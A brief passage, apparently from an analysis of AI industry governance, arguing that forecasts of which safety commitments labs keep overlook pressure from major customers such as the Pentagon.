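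The predictions also overlook pressure from customers, since the alliance studies looked mainly at the two companies that signed the contract. Customers' objections drove the changes to Fable 5 retention, and the Pentagon, as a customer, could punish a supplier as well as leave it. The terms that a lab's largest customers will accept may better predict which of its safety commitments last.
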